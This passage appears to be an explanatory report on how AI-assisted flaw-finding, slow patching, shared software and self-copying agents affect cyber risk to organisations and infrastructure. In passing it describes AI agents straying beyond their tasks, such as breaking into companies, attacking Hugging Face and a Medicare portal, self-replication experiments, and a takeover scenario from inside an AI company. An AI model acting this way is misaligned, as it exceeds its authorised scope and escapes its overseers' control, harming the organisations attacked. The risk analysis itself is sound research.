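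Other software makers are fixing far more flaws too. TechSpot (2026) reports that the Linux kernel now fixes nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, up from about 500. Most are low priority and often in old or obscure code, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* explains that the totals are also high because the kernel's security team gives a catalogue number to every fix that meets a broad definition of a vulnerability. Those 432 appeared in two days because a maintainer was clearing a backlog after six weeks of conferences and holidays.

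In July, Microsoft fixed 570 vulnerabilities in one monthly update, almost triple the previous record, and cited advances in AI as one reason for the increase. Attackers were already exploiting two of them. Fixing the other 568 is a success for defenders if customers install the update before attackers work out how to exploit them.

TechSpot credits the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with helping to find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. Criminals can run the same searches on the same public code.

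### A month of searching government code

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used the strongest available models to search code the government had already published. They reported 407 findings in a month, for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let an outsider run programs on government systems. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

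The £32 doesn't include staff time, which was probably the larger cost. Agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and the organisations already knew about some of the weaknesses or had other protections in place. One team ran six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the one before, and then a person checked every line of the result. The centre reports no figure for false alarms, so the pilot doesn't show how much checking each real flaw required.

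The teams found that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they chose, and that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at searching code. This helps both small organisations and attackers that can't get access to the best model.

The centre plans to extend the work to more departments and to unpublished code. Martin describes another four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, that the government expanded to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible problems. AISI searched a test copy of its own research platform for two weeks and reports that it found and fixed several real issues.

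### When nobody installs the fix

The coordination centre warns that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", and a fix must also be installed. Publishing a fix can even increase the risk to computers that never get it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw.

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once an update was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government listed as under attack. About 8% remained open after a year. Mass attacks on such flaws typically became visible within five days. These figures predate capable AI agents. According to Tech Monitor, the NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation.

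An organisation that takes 55 days to update is exposed for 50 of them if attacks begin on day five. If AI lets attackers start on day one, that exposure rises to 54 days, an increase of only 8%. An organisation that updates in three days goes from no exposure to two days. Faster attacks therefore make the biggest difference to organisations that used to update before attacks began, which helps to explain why the NCSC now wants internet-connected systems updated within hours.

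Some systems have no updates to install because the maker has stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that high costs, skills shortages, divided responsibilities and cultural barriers make it harder for public bodies to replace old systems. Funding has also tended to go to programmes with quick, predictable returns. AI can't modernise this software on its own, and mistakes could do serious harm.

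### The cost of hurrying

Installing an update quickly leaves less time to check that it works. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the agency's rush to fix flaws that AI had found. The other outages have no known link to patching, so they aren't evidence that rushed updates cause failures.

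Installing a fix quickly can still be the better choice. Suppose the garden-centre chain can install a fix immediately or test it for a week first. Installing it immediately carries a 1% chance of shutting the tills for a day, which would cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $500. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of breaking in during that week, and a break-in would cost $200,000, the expected loss from waiting is $200 and the company should test first. If cheap agents raise the chance of a break-in to 2%, the expected loss from waiting rises to $4,000 and the company should install the fix immediately. Failed updates would then become more common even though everyone had made a sensible decision.

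### Many small attacks

Attacks on single organisations already cause large total harm. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) cites government research that estimates the yearly cost to British organisations at £14.7 billion. That is about twice the usual estimate for NotPetya, the most expensive single cyberattack on record, but spread over many victims.

If AI multiplies the number of attacks, as the cost argument predicts, most of the extra harm should appear here first. It had not appeared by the end of August 2026. In the year to that date, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Its previous review had counted 204 nationally significant incidents, so the number fell by about 60% if the agency rated them the same way in both reviews. However, the period ended just before the NCSC noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted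 attacks, and a count of nationally significant incidents may leave out attacks on small victims.

An attack on one company can affect a whole economy. Jaguar Land Rover, a carmaker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the total cost at about £1.9 billion, including business lost by the carmaker's suppliers and dealers.

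### One attack on shared software

An attack on software that many organisations share can harm them all at once. In June 2017, Russian military hackers used a hijacked update for a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, destructive malware that spread by itself. They aimed it at Ukraine, but within hours it had reached companies around the world, and it even hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated total damage at $10 billion.

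More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had fixed one of the main flaws the malware used. But NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines, so it could spread to updated ones.

NotPetya is strong evidence that a deliberate attack can do far more damage than its target would suggest. But the malware followed fixed instructions, so it is not evidence about AI. An AI agent might recognise that it had left its target and stop, as Google's Gemini did after breaking into three companies, or it might find a reason to carry on, as Mythos 5 did.

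On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the fault cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Less than 1% of all Windows computers crashed, so the damage depended more on which organisations used the software than on the number of machines affected.

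Neither an attacker nor an AI agent caused the CrowdStrike fault, so it doesn't show that an attacker could take over such an update system. About 97% of the affected systems were running again within a week, but recovery was easier than it would be after an attack because the data was intact and nobody was trying to obstruct the repairs.

Both events began with a software update. Defenders rely on the same kind of update system to fix a flaw once for everyone, but it can also deliver a mistake or an attack to everyone. Releasing an update to a few machines first limits the damage if it is bad, but leaves the rest exposed for longer to any flaw the update fixes.

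AI can also find flaws in software that almost everyone uses. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws in a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, found with AI's help, could in theory have let attackers take control of web servers without a password. If criminals had found them first, they could have attacked a large part of the web before anyone had a fix.

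### Agents that copy themselves

An AI agent that copied itself from machine to machine could spread as NotPetya did while adapting to each network. Researchers have tested parts of this. Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two open-weight models started a separate running copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The models could already read their own files, so they did not have to break into anything.

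AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divided self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, including obtaining computing power, copying a model's files and keeping the copy running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on more than half of the tasks in 15 of the groups. AISI concluded that the models of the time did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, because they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies. Both studies are now old. The Astra models can take over a whole simulated network, which none of those earlier models could do, so AISI's conclusion may no longer hold.

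The strongest models have very large files and can't run on an ordinary office computer, which still limits how far they could spread. Malware that relies on a model running elsewhere can spread to small machines, but it stops adapting if the company running the model cuts off access. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents didn't need to copy their model because hundreds of them were already running on OpenAI's computers. Credentials, notes and means of access spread instead.

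Whether self-copying software dies out depends on how many new machines each infected machine infects. If that number is *R*₀ when every machine is vulnerable, and a share *v* of machines is protected, it falls to

$$R = R_0(1 - v)$$

The outbreak shrinks if *R*, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects, is below 1. When each infected machine would otherwise infect five others, protecting 80% of machines is just enough to stop the growth. An agent that could use ten different flaws would be harder to stop, because an update for one flaw would leave nearly every machine vulnerable to another. Barriers between networks would then matter more than updates.

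### Physical infrastructure and the forecast to 2028

Computers control electricity switches, dams, water gates, factories and refrigeration. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed to recent attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets as a sign of how easily hostile groups can exploit civilian infrastructure. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid. The attack failed, but the NCSC said it could have cut power to 500,000 people. AsiaOne attributes none of these attacks to AI.

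The NCSC announced its annual review under the headline that Britain was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The forecasts behind the headline are more careful. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes two of them, both rated "highly likely":

| Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attackers use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology | By 2028 |
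| A ransomware attack on critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware | Before 2028 |

British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80–90%. The NCSC also rates it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. News reports differ on whether the deadline for the ransomware forecast is "by" or "before" 2028, which could change it by a year.

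Both infrastructure forecasts could come true without the attack succeeding, causing physical damage or being carried out by an agent from start to finish. An AI-assisted attack that locked a water company's billing system could be enough for the second. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. If 20 a year involved ransomware and each of those had a 5% chance of using AI-powered malware, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such attack in two years (1 − 0.95^40). The 20 and the 5% are invented, but they show that a probability of 80–90% doesn't require attackers to become dramatically more capable.

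A version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which is some evidence that agents can attack industrial systems. But nobody was defending the range, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks on a real power station with engineers on duty.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

A government that finds an AI agent in its power grid may not be able to tell whether a hostile state sent it. When Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked it, it did not know whose agents they were. Someone investigating the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would have seen unauthorised access to a government system, but no sign that it began as health research.

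States have made similar mistakes without AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into US military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel. The United States did not retaliate, and investigators had a few weeks to find out who was responsible.

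No published account describes a state treating an AI accident as a hostile act. The risk of this would be greatest during a crisis, if an agent damaged something important and leaders felt they had to respond quickly. Most infrastructure incidents seem to involve states, as the title of RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* indicates, so suspecting one is a reasonable starting point. But if 2% of the incidents the NCSC handles were accidents caused by AI agents, officials who always blamed a state would mistake an accident for an attack roughly four times a year.

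A developer's records could help prove that an attack was accidental, but only if the developer has noticed the attack. A rival government might also suspect the developer of covering for its own country's spies. Prompt warnings would be more convincing than explanations given after an accusation. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal came 84 days after the break-in, which would be far too slow in a crisis.

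Automated defence does not have to make this danger worse. A system that cuts off an intruder's access works equally well whether the intruder is a spy, a criminal or an AI agent that has strayed from its task. Automatic retaliation would require knowing who was responsible, and neither the FBI nor the NCSC has recommended it.

### Serious harm and catastrophe

A serious attack can bankrupt a company, close a hospital's laboratories or cost billions of dollars. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, led hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The attackers didn't need an AI agent, so AI would only have to make familiar attacks cheaper or more common to cause more harm of this kind.

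A catastrophic attack would kill thousands of people, or cut off power, water or food supplies across much of a country for weeks. No cyberattack has come close to this. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, about 0.01% of the world's economic output that year. The best-known estimates of larger losses come from hypothetical scenarios. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes malware that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million Americans without power, at a cost of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The scenario is not evidence that anyone could carry out such an attack.

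An attack on that scale would have to succeed at many sites at once. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of ten power companies, and the companies' systems have nothing in common, the chance of succeeding at all ten is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same vulnerable software, the chance could be close to 50%. The same AI agent can attack every site at once, which used to take ten skilled teams, but it still has to deal with the differences between the sites. Agents could also cause a catastrophe by taking control from inside an AI company, as in Cotra's scenario, but that depends on their aims as well as their hacking ability.

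The attacker would also have to prevent repairs. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A grid that no longer has the staff or equipment to do this could stay down much longer after the same attack, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out.
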